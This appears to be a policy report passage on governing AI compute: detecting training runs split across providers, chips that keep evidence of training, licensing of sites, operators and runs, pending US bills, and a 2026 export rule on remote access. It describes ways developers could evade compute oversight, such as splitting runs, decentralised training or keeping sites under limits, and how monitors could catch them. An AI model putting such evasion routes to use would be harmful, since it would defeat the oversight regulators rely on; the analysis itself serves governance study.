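Dividing a training run among providers makes it slower and less efficient, and it becomes less practical as the run grows. A run of 5 × 10^26 operations would need more than five parts to stay below a limit of 10^26, and more than fifty to stay below 10^25. Heim and colleagues expect that a developer would struggle to find even ten providers with enough capacity, let alone use them all without anyone noticing.

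Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, describe how an authority could piece together a training run that has been split into smaller jobs. Providers would report every job that might belong to a larger run. For a limit of 10^26 operations, Seferis and Fist suggest that reporting start at 10^24, which 1,000 H100s reach in about a month at 40% of their peak. They classify jobs by total operations, operations per second, and the speed of the links between servers. They class a job as training if it is high on all three measures, and as possible training if it is high on only one or two. They argue that disguising a job does little to defeat this test, because a customer can add false activity but can't avoid the computation that training requires.

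A central body would then add up the computation in each customer's jobs, whether they ran in sequence or ran in parallel and exchanged a lot of data. It would send inspectors if the total exceeded the limit, or if the customer was computing fast enough to train a leading model within three or four years. With a limit of 10^26 operations and a period of three years, about 2,600 H100s would reach that speed. With a limit of 10^25, about 260 would be enough, and the inspectors would visit a great many ordinary companies.

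Seferis and Fist conclude, by argument rather than experiment, that detection is probably feasible. Their argument assumes that fewer than ten providers can host the largest runs, and that these providers record the necessary measurements, know who their customers are, and report large jobs to one another or to a central body. It also assumes that developers want a finished model within about 18 months, so a detection method is good enough if it forces them to take three years or more.

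The second and fifth assumptions seem safe. The first holds for the very largest runs, but dozens of specialist providers could host part of one. The third matters more than the paper suggests, because the calculation adds up jobs customer by customer and so can't be more reliable than the identity checks it depends on. The fourth is mostly still a proposal. Nobody has set up the central body, and a large provider that didn't report to it, perhaps because it was in another country, would leave a gap in every total.

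They also point out that if the parts of a training run hardly needed to exchange data, nothing in the traffic would connect them. The experiments they cite, from 2023 and 2024, cut the traffic about 500-fold, but only for models of up to a billion parameters on four groups of eight chips. Decentralised training has advanced since then, as a later section explains.

### Chips that keep evidence

All of these methods infer training from its side effects. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes that the chips should keep direct evidence of training for an inspector to check. The proposal is meant to work even between rival governments that expect each other to cheat.

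Protected software on each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the parameters in the chip's memory, as a fingerprint of the model the chip was working on. The developer would keep a full transcript of every training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model. An inspector would take a random sample of chips and ask the developer to match each snapshot to a transcript. The two sides would then verify together that training according to the transcript produces those parameters. A snapshot that matched no declared run would be evidence of a hidden one. Governments would also track chips from the factory, so that nobody could keep an undeclared stock.

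Inspectors can look for a hidden run by checking a small random sample of a company's chips. If the run used a tenth of the chips and left a snapshot on each, inspecting 44 would give a 99% chance of finding at least one snapshot. If it used a hundredth of the chips, inspectors would need to check about 460 for the same chance. These sample sizes are about the same whether the company has 10,000 chips or a million.

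Unlike a power meter, the evidence would also let an inspector establish how much compute a run used, what data went into it, how much of it was reinforcement learning, and how the finished model performs on agreed tests. That would suit a licence with conditions. But an inspection covers the past few months, so it might not expose a forbidden 90-day run until after the developer had copied the model. It would deter companies that expect to still be in business when a fine is due, but would do little to stop anyone else.

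Shavit presented the scheme as a list of problems still to be solved. Researchers would need a reliable way to prove that a transcript produced a given model and that no other transcript could have done so. The software on the chip has to withstand attack by a government that owns the chip. Many of the hundreds of thousands of AI chips sold by 2023 lacked the necessary security features, and companies have since installed millions more that an authority would have to check one chip model at a time. The scheme can't reliably detect training runs small enough to be done on unmonitored chips, and that size grows with every year of delay.

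### What each method gives away

A developer may accept that the government should know about its training runs but still object to showing a cloud company how it trains. Methods for telling what a customer is running differ greatly in how much they expose.

| Method | What someone else collects | What could leak |
|---|---|---|
| Billing records | Chips, configuration and hours | Size and timing of a project |
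| Readings from the chips | Power, temperature, memory use and activity, once a second | When training starts and stops; perhaps the rough size of the model |
| Probe on a chip's power cable | Up to 10 million readings a second | Possibly the model's design, its parameters or users' text |
| Meter on the building | A few readings a second | When the site is training |
| Snapshots and transcripts | Fingerprints, checked jointly with the developer | The model and its training data, if the protection fails |

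Rahman and Tajdari say their readings preserve privacy because they don't include a model's parameters, training data or settings. The readings do leave these out, but they can still show when a customer trained a model, which is valuable to a competitor, and the provider may be one. The probe poses a more serious privacy risk. Gargiulo and Kulp note that other researchers have used physical signals to recover the design and parameters of models, and even to reconstruct what users wrote. Their classifier worked almost as well with 1/256 as many readings, so an inspector could record much less, though nobody has shown how much the readings must be reduced to be safe.

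The building meter offers the best trade-off of the five options. It measures the whole site's power too slowly to follow individual calculations, it doesn't depend on the owner's software, and the authority can own it. It can't show which tenant is training, so it suits a developer with its own data centre better than a cloud company with hundreds of customers. For rented chips, billing records and the customer's declaration already give a regulator most of what it needs to decide whom to question.

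Customers may eventually be able to prove facts about their own work. Many recent chips have a sealed area that can confirm which program ran without revealing anything else about it. Heim and colleagues thought this could let a developer show that it had run a safety test or left certain data out of training, but nobody had fully tested the technique for this use when they wrote.

Until then, they suggest that providers keep the measurements to themselves and report a customer only when they have reasonable grounds for suspicion. That protects honest customers well, but it conflicts with the plan for catching divided runs. No single part of a divided run looks suspicious, so the central body needs to hear about every large job. Seferis and Fist would replace customers' names with code numbers, but so few companies can rent 10,000 chips at a time that anyone in the industry could probably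 work out which number belonged to whom.

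## Approving or refusing a large cluster

An authority that knows who controls a cluster and roughly what it is running still has to decide whether to allow the cluster. The United States has no general licence for building a large cluster or starting a training run domestically, and its export licences concern foreign customers. The available guides to how such a decision would work are bills in Congress and other industries that need advance permission.

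### Licensing the building, the company or the run

Under a building licence, the owner would apply before construction starts, or at the latest before the chips arrive. Officials could examine the site's size, power supply, security and expected tenants, but not the models to be trained there, because nobody would have designed them yet. By approving the building, they would approve every training run in it. Chips that stay in service for five years have time for 20 consecutive 90-day runs. If training methods become three times as efficient each year, a run three years after the site opens would achieve as much as an opening-day run with 27 times the operations. The tenants may also change, as they have at SpaceX's data centres.

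A building licence is better suited to controlling equipment. The authority could require a power meter that it owns, a record of every chip, access for inspectors and a tested way to disconnect a customer. These cost less to set up during construction than afterwards. The authority could also cap the size of sites if the aim is to slow the growth of computing power rather than to judge particular models.

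A licence for the operator would resemble a banking licence. The company would apply once and renew every few years, showing who owns it, how it protects its models from theft, who can order a training run to stop, and how its earlier models behaved. The licence would be valid at any provider, which suits a company like OpenAI that rents from several. Companies would also have much less reason to split a training run into smaller jobs, since they would need the licence whatever the size of each job. But a well-run company can still train a dangerous model. Withdrawing the licence would stop everything the company does, so officials might hesitate to use that power.

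Licensing each training run would target the risk most directly. The developer would apply some weeks ahead and state the planned number of operations, the data, the test results of its previous model and its plans for securing the new one. Compute providers could enforce the decision by refusing to start a large job without a licence number, much as Heim and colleagues proposed. The regulator's workload looks manageable if the threshold rises with the size of the largest runs, because Kumar and Manning expected only 14 to 16 models a year to use at least a tenth as much computing power as the largest run.

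A training run is hard to define because developers do many experiments before the final run and may continue reinforcement learning on the same model for months after its release. An authority could instead license a budget of operations for a model and everything developed from it, with tests at fixed points. A developer using a tenth of New Carlisle for the 90-day run described earlier would use the first 10% of its budget by day 9. It could keep training while officials read the test results, and stop only if they objected.

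### What reactors and drugs teach about timing

American nuclear regulators used to require one permit to build a plant and a separate licence to run it. Long Island's Shoreham plant was built for about $6 billion but never operated commercially because local and state governments refused to take part in an evacuation plan. In 1989 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission created a combined licence, which approves construction and operation together and lists in advance the tests the finished plant must pass. The procedure is still slow. The owners of the Vogtle plant in Georgia applied for two reactors in March 2008 and got their licence in February 2012. NuScale, which designs small reactors, says it spent more than $500 million on the application for its first design.

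Four years is most of a chip's working life, so nobody should copy the timetable. The lesson is that an authority should settle the conditions for running a site before the owner pays for it. A company that builds a $4 billion cluster under one licence, then applies for a second under unwritten criteria, faces a version of Shoreham's problem. Its position is milder because AI chips can serve customers while the application is pending, whereas an unlicensed reactor earns nothing.

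Drug approval shows how officials can decide in stages. A company that wants to test a new drug on people for the first time must wait 30 days, and may then begin unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objects. The company starts with a small group and uses the results to justify larger trials. When it applies to sell the drug, the FDA aims to decide within 10 months, or 6 for priority drugs, plus 60 days at the start for a new substance. The application fee was about $4.3 million in the 2025 fiscal year. That is little compared with the cost of research, which Wouters, McKee and Luyten estimated in 2020 at a median of $985 million per new drug, including failures.

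Officials who license in stages don't have to predict the whole outcome at the start. This approach only partly suits AI training. A developer can test a half-trained model, but a skill may appear late and without warning, and a thief can copy the parameters at any stage. What happens when officials miss a deadline matters as much as the deadline itself. If the application is then approved automatically, as it is for first drug trials, an understaffed office will let risky runs through. Automatic refusal would allow the same office to stop an industry without giving a reason.

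### What the bills in Congress would do

Several bills would let American officials stop a model or a data centre. Any that Congress has not passed by the end of its term on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) in the U.S. Senate in March 2026, and in September he and Representative Greg Casar proposed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), in the U.S. House of Representatives, has sponsors from both parties, led by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. Senate negotiators have also been drafting a bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes it, drawing on a Reuters report.

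| Proposal | What officials could stop | Role of compute | Last known status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Development and release of advanced AI; superintelligence permanently | Covers systems trained with 10^25 operations or more | Introduced 23 September 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Development, release or internal use of a model, in an emergency | Covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations | Introduced 23 July 2026; in committee in September |
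| Senate draft | Release of models judged unsafe | None reported | No text published by 14 September 2026 |
| Data Center Moratorium Act (S. 4214) | Building or upgrading AI data centres | Covers sites above 20 megawatts, among others | In committee since 25 March 2026 |

Only the moratorium would regulate computing power itself. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act and the FRONTIER Act define which models they cover by the compute used in training, but neither would require permission to build a data centre.

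The **Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act** is the closest of the four to a full licensing system. Development of advanced AI would stop immediately and could resume only after a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules (Stan, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, 2026). Any company building or selling advanced AI would then need a charter from the department, in effect an operator licence. Companies would also submit plans before developing a system and get final approval before releasing it (Roll Call, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026).

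The pause would apply at 10^25 operations, the same threshold as the EU's, and so would affect developers well beyond the leading laboratories. It also has no end date. The Department of Homeland Security opened within months of its founding law, but it absorbed 22 existing agencies. A Department of Artificial Intelligence would have to hire many of its experts from the companies it regulates, or compete with those companies for staff.

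The permanent ban requires an even harder judgement. Sanders and Casar's one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, says it covers systems that match or exceed human abilities "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. Some people might argue that models already on sale meet this standard. Stan describes the bill's standard as beating human performance in most domains or tasks, which is a higher bar. There is no agreed test for either version. The ban also covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, and officials would presumably want to identify such a system before it made an attempt.

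People who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face what the sponsors call a "corporate death penalty". The bill has little chance in a Republican-controlled Congress, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times. Even the Alliance for Secure AI, which wants an enforceable AI deal with China, praised the sponsors but told Roll Call it preferred "a more measured approach".

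**The FRONTIER Act** would let a developer start any training run. Companies with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would have to publish a safety plan, pay for a yearly audit and register with the Commerce Department. The register would be public, and *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, notes that companies would have to disclose their beneficial owners. Companies with over $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending would also have to hire a government-licensed verifier, which could access their records at any time. If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the model to the Secretary of Commerce, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

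The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident must involve the model helping with weapons, committing a crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. This power applies to every developer above 10^26 operations, including a new laboratory with no revenue.

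The steps after an order are unusually precise, and they would suit a licence refusal as well:

| Step | Time limit |
|---|---|
| Developer asks for a hearing on a provisional order | 10 days from receiving the order |
| Secretary holds the hearing and decides | 30 days from the request |
| Provisional order lapses | After 45 days, or 7 days after the hearing decision if that is sooner |
| Final order lapses | After 90 days, unless the Secretary makes a new finding |
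| Secretary answers a request to lift an order | 14 days |

One provisional order followed by one final order could stop a model for 135 days. At the hearing, the Secretary must show that adequate evidence supports the order. A developer generally can't go to court until the order is final, and then only to the federal district court in Washington. That court must set a schedule within 10 days, and the order stays in force during the case unless the court decides otherwise. Judges would ask whether the decision was arbitrary or unlawful, rather than decide for themselves whether the model was dangerous.

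To limit evasion, an order also covers modified versions of the model and later models trained in substantial part on its outputs, unless it provides otherwise. This includes distilled models that a compute threshold could miss. The order binds anyone who knows of it and takes part in the activity it forbids. A cloud company that kept renting out chips for a suspended run would probably be bound, so the bill might regulate computing power even though it never mentions data centres.

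Other parts of the bill are weaker. It defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, so read literally, an unfinished model doesn't count until it passes that total. The 90-day run of 5 × 10^26 operations would pass it on day 18. Officials could also raise the compute threshold but never lower it, even though better methods reduce the computing needed for a given ability every year. And Trahan's office describes the emergency power as the only way any federal body could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophe. Congress would close off other routes and stop the states from imposing new duties like those in California's and New York's laws.

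LegiScan's bill-tracking page, *FRONTIER Act* (2026), lists the bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, with no action since its referral.

**The Senate draft.** John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a draft that would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks and let the government block the release of certain unsafe models. Companies could challenge a block in federal court. Stan reports that the negotiators still disagreed about how much power the government should have and who should run the safety tests. The power to block would apply at release, well after a compute licence would, and it would not stop a developer from using a model internally or a thief from copying it.

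For now, developers can choose whether to share models with the federal government before release. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* says President Trump set up this voluntary process by executive order in June 2026.

### Permits that already hold up data centres

Officials can already delay a data centre for reasons unrelated to what its chips compute. Texas has paused grid approvals for data centres. Under Senate Bill 6, a 2025 state law that predates the pause, customers who want a grid connection of 75 megawatts or more must pay at least $100,000 for an initial study and disclose whether they are seeking a similar connection elsewhere in the state. That is enough power for about 37,000 H100s, including cooling and other overheads.

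A large site needs power before it can open, so grid approval comes early enough to be a useful check. But an agency can refuse only on grounds its governing law allows. A grid regulator would probably lose in court if it refused a site because it feared the AI models to be trained there. A builder with its own gas turbines may not need grid approval, and a company refused in one state can apply in another.

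The moratorium bill would make this kind of delay national policy. It would stop anyone from starting or continuing to build or upgrade AI data centres until Congress passed certain laws and expressly ended the ban. Those laws would have to make the federal government approve AI products before release, prevent job losses caused by AI, share the companies' wealth with the public, and let affected communities reject a data centre. New sites could not raise anyone's electricity bill, worsen climate change or receive subsidies, and they would have to create union jobs.

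The moratorium bill covers any site used to develop or run AI models "at scale", a term it does not define. It also covers any site above 20 megawatts that can supply at least 20 kilowatts to a single rack or that uses liquid cooling. By the power figures used earlier, 20 megawatts supports about 9,800 H100s, close to the smallest cluster that outsiders can usually find, so the limit is practical to enforce. However, it could also cover sites unrelated to AI, such as a liquid-cooled cryptocurrency mine.

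The ban on upgrades would even stop an owner from replacing old chips with faster ones. Existing sites could keep running, however, and the bill doesn't limit what anyone trains in them. The Secretary of Energy could inspect sites and issue subpoenas, and would publish quarterly reports on each site's water use, noise, wages and financing. The reports wouldn't have to cover the number of chips or what they are used for, so officials would learn almost nothing from them about the models inside.

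The bill would also ban the export of chips and computers for AI data centres to countries without comparable laws. Few countries, if any, have laws that meet the whole list, so the ban would stop most American exports of AI hardware.

### What a 90-day review would cost

Companies object to licensing mainly because of delay, and the hardware part of that cost is easy to estimate. New Carlisle cost $39.3 billion, so a tenth of it cost about $3.93 billion. If the equipment loses its value evenly over five years, 90 idle days cost:

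$3.93 billion × 90 ÷ (5 × 365) ≈ $194 million

With a three-year life, the figure is $323 million. Renting the same computing power at $1.80 per H100-hour would cost about $318 million, so the estimates are at least of the same order. The five-year figure somewhat overstates the lost value because the total includes buildings and power equipment that outlast the chips, but it also leaves out interest on the money.

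The hardware cost of a review depends much more on when it takes place than on how long it lasts. Leaving chips idle for 90 days before a 90-day training run would double the run's hardware cost, but a developer would rarely have to do this. If officials reviewed a building licence while the owner arranged land and power, the chips wouldn't have arrived yet and the direct cost would be close to zero. An existing cluster could serve customers or run small experiments during a review.

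Losing ground to competitors does more harm, though it is harder to measure. If compute for the largest training runs grows fourfold a year and methods become three times as efficient, the effective compute behind the leading models grows about 1.8-fold in 90 days. A developer that waits alone falls behind by that much. If all its rivals wait too, none falls behind the others, which is one reason companies might accept a rule they would never follow voluntarily. They would still lose ground to any rival in a country without the rule.

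To justify its $194 million cost, a review would have to cut the chance of a $1 billion disaster by about 19 percentage points, which is implausible for most training runs. For a $100 billion disaster, a cut of about 0.2 points would be enough. People who disagree about licensing often disagree about which of these disasters is realistic, and that can't be determined from the cost of hardware or the length of a review.

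### Whether officials could tell what to refuse

A nuclear regulator can check a reactor design against a numerical goal. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's goal is less than one accident that seriously damages the reactor core in 10,000 years of operation. Nobody can calculate a comparable figure for an AI model, let alone one that doesn't exist yet. The FRONTIER Act has licensed verifiers judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Two competent verifiers could easily reach opposite answers from the same evidence.

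The FRONTIER Act also requires a technical assessment before a final order only if the Secretary has published methods for making one, so a Secretary who published none could issue a final order without an assessment. A separate bill would require the Energy Department to develop tests. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reported in October 2025 that the department would have 90 days to start standardised evaluations of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, checking for loss of control, scheming and help with weapons, among other dangers.

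Ninety days is enough to start testing, but officials would need much longer to learn which results predict harm. Until then, they can set conditions they know how to check. An engineer can check whether a site is secure against theft, whether its meter works and whether the operator can stop a job within minutes, so these are good conditions for a building or operator licence. To refuse a particular run because the model might be dangerous, officials would have to predict harm, which they can't yet do reliably unless the developer's previous model has failed a test. An authority that starts with the checkable conditions would at least have inspectors and contacts in place by the time better tests exist.

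### Who gains, and who could abuse the power

Licences tend to favour companies that already have them. OpenAI's chief executive and Microsoft both proposed licensing in 2023, which made smaller developers suspicious. A high threshold reduces this problem, because a company that can afford a run far above 10^26 operations can also afford lawyers. Delays would still hurt newcomers more, because a large cloud company can switch its chips to other customers during a review, while a new laboratory with one cluster and no product may have to pay for idle machines. The moratorium would be even harder on newcomers, since existing owners would keep about 20 million H100-equivalents and nobody else could build.

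An authority could reduce this advantage by charging small applicants less, not limiting the number of licences, and setting a deadline that runs from the day an application is complete. It could also publish each decision so that newcomers can see what earlier applicants had to show.

Officials could also abuse their discretion by delaying one company to help another, or by using a licence to obtain political favours from a company whose models answer millions of people's questions. The FRONTIER Act gives the final decision to the Secretary of Commerce, a member of the president's cabinet. The Secretary must consult the new Under Secretary for AI Security but can ignore the advice.

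As safeguards, the bill requires the Secretary to give written reasons, notify Congress within three days and meet the deadlines above, and it bars the Secretary from repeating a provisional order unless the facts are materially different. But the Secretary must publish only final orders, renewals and decisions to lift an order. A provisional order could stop a model for six weeks, about half the schedule of a 90-day run, before the public heard of it or a court could review it. An independent commission with members from both parties would be harder for a president to direct, though it would probably be slower, and companies would lobby it just as hard.

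### Arguments for a different target

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argued in 2023 that licensing is neither feasible nor effective against AI risks. Training a model of any given ability keeps getting cheaper, they say, so an authority would have to control more and more people to keep that ability out of the wrong hands. Licensing could also increase the risks by leaving AI in the control of a few companies, because a single flaw can affect thousands of products if they all depend on the same few models. They would rather strengthen the defences attackers have to get through, such as those of computer networks.

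Their first argument is strong against a licence meant to keep an ability out of reach permanently, because by the estimates given earlier, the operations needed for a given result fall to a tenth in 15 to 25 months. A licence aimed at the largest new runs is meant only to give officials and defenders a year or two of warning before the same ability becomes cheap to develop. Narayanan and Kapoor's preferred defences also need that time. Their second argument is harder to answer. Even a licence that works as intended would probably leave fewer companies developing the most advanced models, and the authority would have to accept that or spend money to keep competitors in business.

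Fist and Khan (2026) support pacing AI development but would act on automated AI research, in which AI systems design and test new models, rather than on data centres. A halt on building data centres would leave existing chips available, and a developer whose AI systems find better methods could keep improving its models without new ones. Acting on the research instead would spare hospitals, shops and other customers who need data centres for ordinary purposes.

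Parts of this idea have reached Congress. In the sponsors' announcement, carried in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, Casar said their bill would immediately halt "the capacity for AI to develop new AI instead of humans". The FRONTIER Act's orders can restrict a model's internal use, including automated research. Unlike the Senate draft, both would apply before a company releases anything.

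But someone would have to draw a line between a model that helps an engineer write code and one that directs the research, and many projects would fall in between. Automated research also consists largely of inference and short experiments, and no outside measurement can show whether a person or a model chose the next experiment. Inspectors would have to work inside the company, with access to its records and permission to question its staff. A building licence is much less precise, but it could require the company to grant that access before the site opens.

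## The United States licensing of data centres abroad

While Congress debates its bills, the US government has begun using its existing export powers to require licences for one kind of access to compute. The rule took effect on 19 November 2026 and applies to data centres outside the United States that supply large amounts of computing power to companies from China, Russia, Iran and 19 other countries under American arms embargoes, or from Macau.

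### From rationing countries to screening customers

BIS first tried to control which countries received AI chips. Its AI Diffusion Rule, published in January 2025 in the last days of the Biden administration, divided countries into three groups. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) lists 18 allies that could have imported AI chips almost freely, including Japan, Germany and Taiwan. Embargoed countries would have received none, and dozens of countries in between, such as India, Israel and Poland, would each have had a national cap on the total computing power of the chips they imported.

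A company in a capped country could escape the cap by becoming an approved operator, which would have let it import more than six times as much computing power as the rest of its country combined. Operators from the United States and some allied countries could get a single approval to build almost anywhere if they kept at least 75% of their controlled chips at home or in allied countries. This approval was similar to the operator licence described in the previous section. Small buyers needed no licence for up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s.

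Industry and allied governments protested, and in May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. No general rule replaced it for the next year and a half. In March 2026 officials drafted a rule that would have tied approval to the size of the cluster, then withdrew it. The administration negotiated some large approvals individually, including Saudi Arabia's. Morgan Lewis' *Key US export controls considerations for global data center projects* (2026) notes that the administration promised "rigorous security and reporting requirements" when it announced an authorisation for Middle Eastern countries.

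In January 2026, BIS relaxed its policy on chip exports to China on the condition that buyers screen their own customers, so that prohibited companies couldn't use the chips over a network. On 31 May, it confirmed that Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries needed a licence to receive advanced chips wherever those subsidiaries were located, according to CM Trade Law's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau* (2026).

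A Chinese developer's subsidiary in Malaysia therefore couldn't buy the chips without a licence, but it could apparently rent them from another company there, and many such subsidiaries did. In *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, Singh cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that rented foreign capacity could make up a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026 and a third a year later.

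### One operator's customers

The new rule, section 744.24 of the export regulations, requires a licence to ship AI chips, or servers containing them, to a data centre if the shipper knows that it provides more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP to companies from the restricted countries. A company counts as being from one of those countries if it or its ultimate parent (the company at the top of its chain of owners) has its headquarters there. The official text, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), refers to AI throughout as "super intelligence", following a presidential order on terminology.

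Suppose a Malaysian company owns two data centres, one in Johor with 3,000 H100s and one near Kuala Lumpur with 2,000. It bought the chips legally, and three of its customers have some connection with China. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) calculates that 758 H100s are enough to exceed the limit.

| Customer | H100s rented | Aggregate TPP | Position under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
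| Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese AI developer | 500 in Johor, 400 near Kuala Lumpur | 14.2 million | Over the limit if the sites are linked, under it at each site if not |
| Thai software company training a model for a Chinese bank | 1,000 in Johor | 15.8 million | Over the limit, although the customer isn't Chinese |
| Chinese online shop | 800 in Johor | 12.7 million | Excluded if the chips only rank and suggest products |

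The result for the Singapore subsidiary depends on how the operator's data centres are connected. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) explains that data centres are linked if physical or digital connections let them operate together by sharing resources, balancing workloads and replicating data. Most cloud companies do some of this so that a fault at one site doesn't interrupt service.

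The Thai company counts because the rule also covers access through intermediaries. According to BIS's introduction to the rule, this includes a customer that trains models for a restricted company, takes part in training them, or provides models to one. The last category is very broad. If a French company ran a chatbot on 1,000 of these chips and had one Chinese subsidiary among its thousands of subscribers, a literal reading might cover the French company. The operator could not know about that subscriber unless its contract with the French company required disclosure, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expects that many contracts will need rewriting for this reason.

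The online shop falls under an exception for commercial recommender systems, which BIS considers less of a threat to national security. The system must be designed and used only to rank, filter or suggest products, services or content, and the company shipping the chips must report the arrangement to BIS. Software that generates new content doesn't qualify, so the shop would lose the exception if it added a chatbot to the same system. An operator checking this from outside would need a test that distinguishes a recommender from a chatbot. The published work on workload classification doesn't provide one.

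### New orders and old contracts

Now the operator wants to buy 1,000 B200s for a customer with no connection to China. It needs a licence simply because it is a Malaysian company in Malaysia. The rule requires one for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever their use, because BIS thinks these countries have a higher risk of diversion. An American company's data centre in Johor would be exempt from this requirement if its supplier sent BIS monthly reports. According to Holland & Knight, the United Arab Emirates has a separate licence requirement, with an exception for deals that involve only pre-approved companies.

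If the operator's data centre were in Japan, the order could still need a licence under section 744.24. This depends on whether the data centre serves restricted companies above the limit, even if the ordered chips would not serve them. Read literally, the rule would require approval for even a few replacement servers. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) therefore suggests that operators consider separating the compute that serves restricted customers from the rest. An operator could do this to comply, but could also use several sites to keep each one under 758 H100s.

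To show that it doesn't know of a prohibited use, the seller must collect information about the data centre's checks on its own customers, including whether anyone in a restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls those customers. If the data centre refuses to provide this information or doesn't have it, the seller is presumed to know of a prohibited use and needs a licence to go ahead, unless it resolves the doubt.

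BIS can use the supply of chips to reach foreign companies that the January 2024 proposal largely missed. A Malaysian operator may never deal with BIS, but it will probably want more Nvidia chips, and no seller can safely supply them until the operator answers questions about its customers. Buying a server assembled in Taiwan doesn't avoid this check either. BIS normally exempts foreign products with a small share of American parts, but sellers can't rely on that exemption here if they know of a prohibited use.

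Chips already installed are harder to deal with. If the operator's Singapore customer went from using 600 H100s in Johor to using 900, no chips would cross a border, but BIS would treat the change of use as a transfer within Malaysia, which requires a licence. Whoever holds the chips must get that licence, even if somebody else imported them. Suppliers who ship without a licence must warn buyers of this requirement in advance.

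For customers who were already above the limit on 19 November, the data centre must obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions". According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, applying by that date isn't enough, so the operator could lose a customer because BIS was slow. The rule also applies this duty to anyone providing a "significant volume" of compute, but doesn't define the phrase. WilmerHale infer that BIS probably means the 12,000,000 limit, but point out that the rule doesn't identify which prohibition such a licence would lift. The operator therefore can't be sure whether continuing the service without a licence would be illegal or would only make BIS less willing to approve its next order.

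The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026) cites an earlier report that the rule would exempt American-run data centres that blocked users in embargoed countries. Section 744.24 as published has no such exemption, so Microsoft or Amazon would need a licence to serve a large Chinese customer from Johor, just as the Malaysian company would.

### Whether BIS has the power

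For 17 years BIS had advised that renting out computing power was outside its rules. It reasoned in January 2009, and reaffirmed in 2014, that a cloud provider exports nothing because the user receives no goods, software or technology. Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) concludes that the new rule narrows this position considerably without abandoning it.

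Congress seemed to agree that remote access needed a new law. Representative Michael Lawler introduced the Remote Access Security Act to extend export controls to computing power used over a network. He told colleagues that the existing controls on physical exports didn't cover such use (Global News, *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech*). The House passed the bill by an overwhelming majority in January 2026 (Li, 2026, *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*), but it hasn't become law. BIS had argued for the bill, apparently on the premise that it needed the extra power. A company challenging the rule would certainly cite that argument against the agency.

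BIS can reply that it is regulating chips rather than a service. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the law behind most of its powers, defines an in-country transfer as a change in the end use or end user of an item within the same foreign country. When a chip switches from serving a Malaysian bank to serving a Chinese AI developer, its use has arguably changed. An agency can also ask for a clearer law without conceding that it has no power under the old one.

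This reply works better for some parts of the rule than others. BIS has long restricted exports according to what the buyer will do with the goods, so it has a strong basis for making a new shipment depend on the data centre's expected customers. Treating a new customer for installed chips as a transfer is less natural but fits the definition. The reply is weakest for the 90-day duty, because a data centre that has served the same Chinese company since 2025 hasn't changed anything that BIS could treat as a transfer. BIS might then have to rely on its threat to withhold future chips.

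BIS also claims that some rentals have been illegal since 2023. That year it restricted exports to third countries "for an entity" with its headquarters in China. It now reads this as covering any data centre where such a company uses more than half of the compute. The older control has no minimum size, so it can cover rentals below the new limit. For example, a Chinese company that rents 600 of the 1,000 H100s in a data centre gets only 9.5 million TPP, well below the new limit, but on BIS's reading the older control applies because the company uses 60% of the compute.

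National Law Review describes this as a retroactive ban, since few companies had understood the 2023 rule that way. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past deployments "significant but contestable". BIS says companies that broke the older rule should report themselves. For some operators, applying to continue an existing service would mean disclosing an arrangement that BIS may consider a past violation. They might prefer to end the contract quietly, in which case BIS would not learn of it.

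A lawsuit would be difficult because the 2018 act exempts BIS from most of the ordinary law on challenging agency decisions. A company would have to show that BIS exceeded its authority under the statute or violated the Constitution, not merely that the rule was unreasonable. Many of the affected companies are also foreign and rely on BIS to approve their next shipment, so they have little reason to antagonise it.

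### Megaspeed and the willingness to enforce

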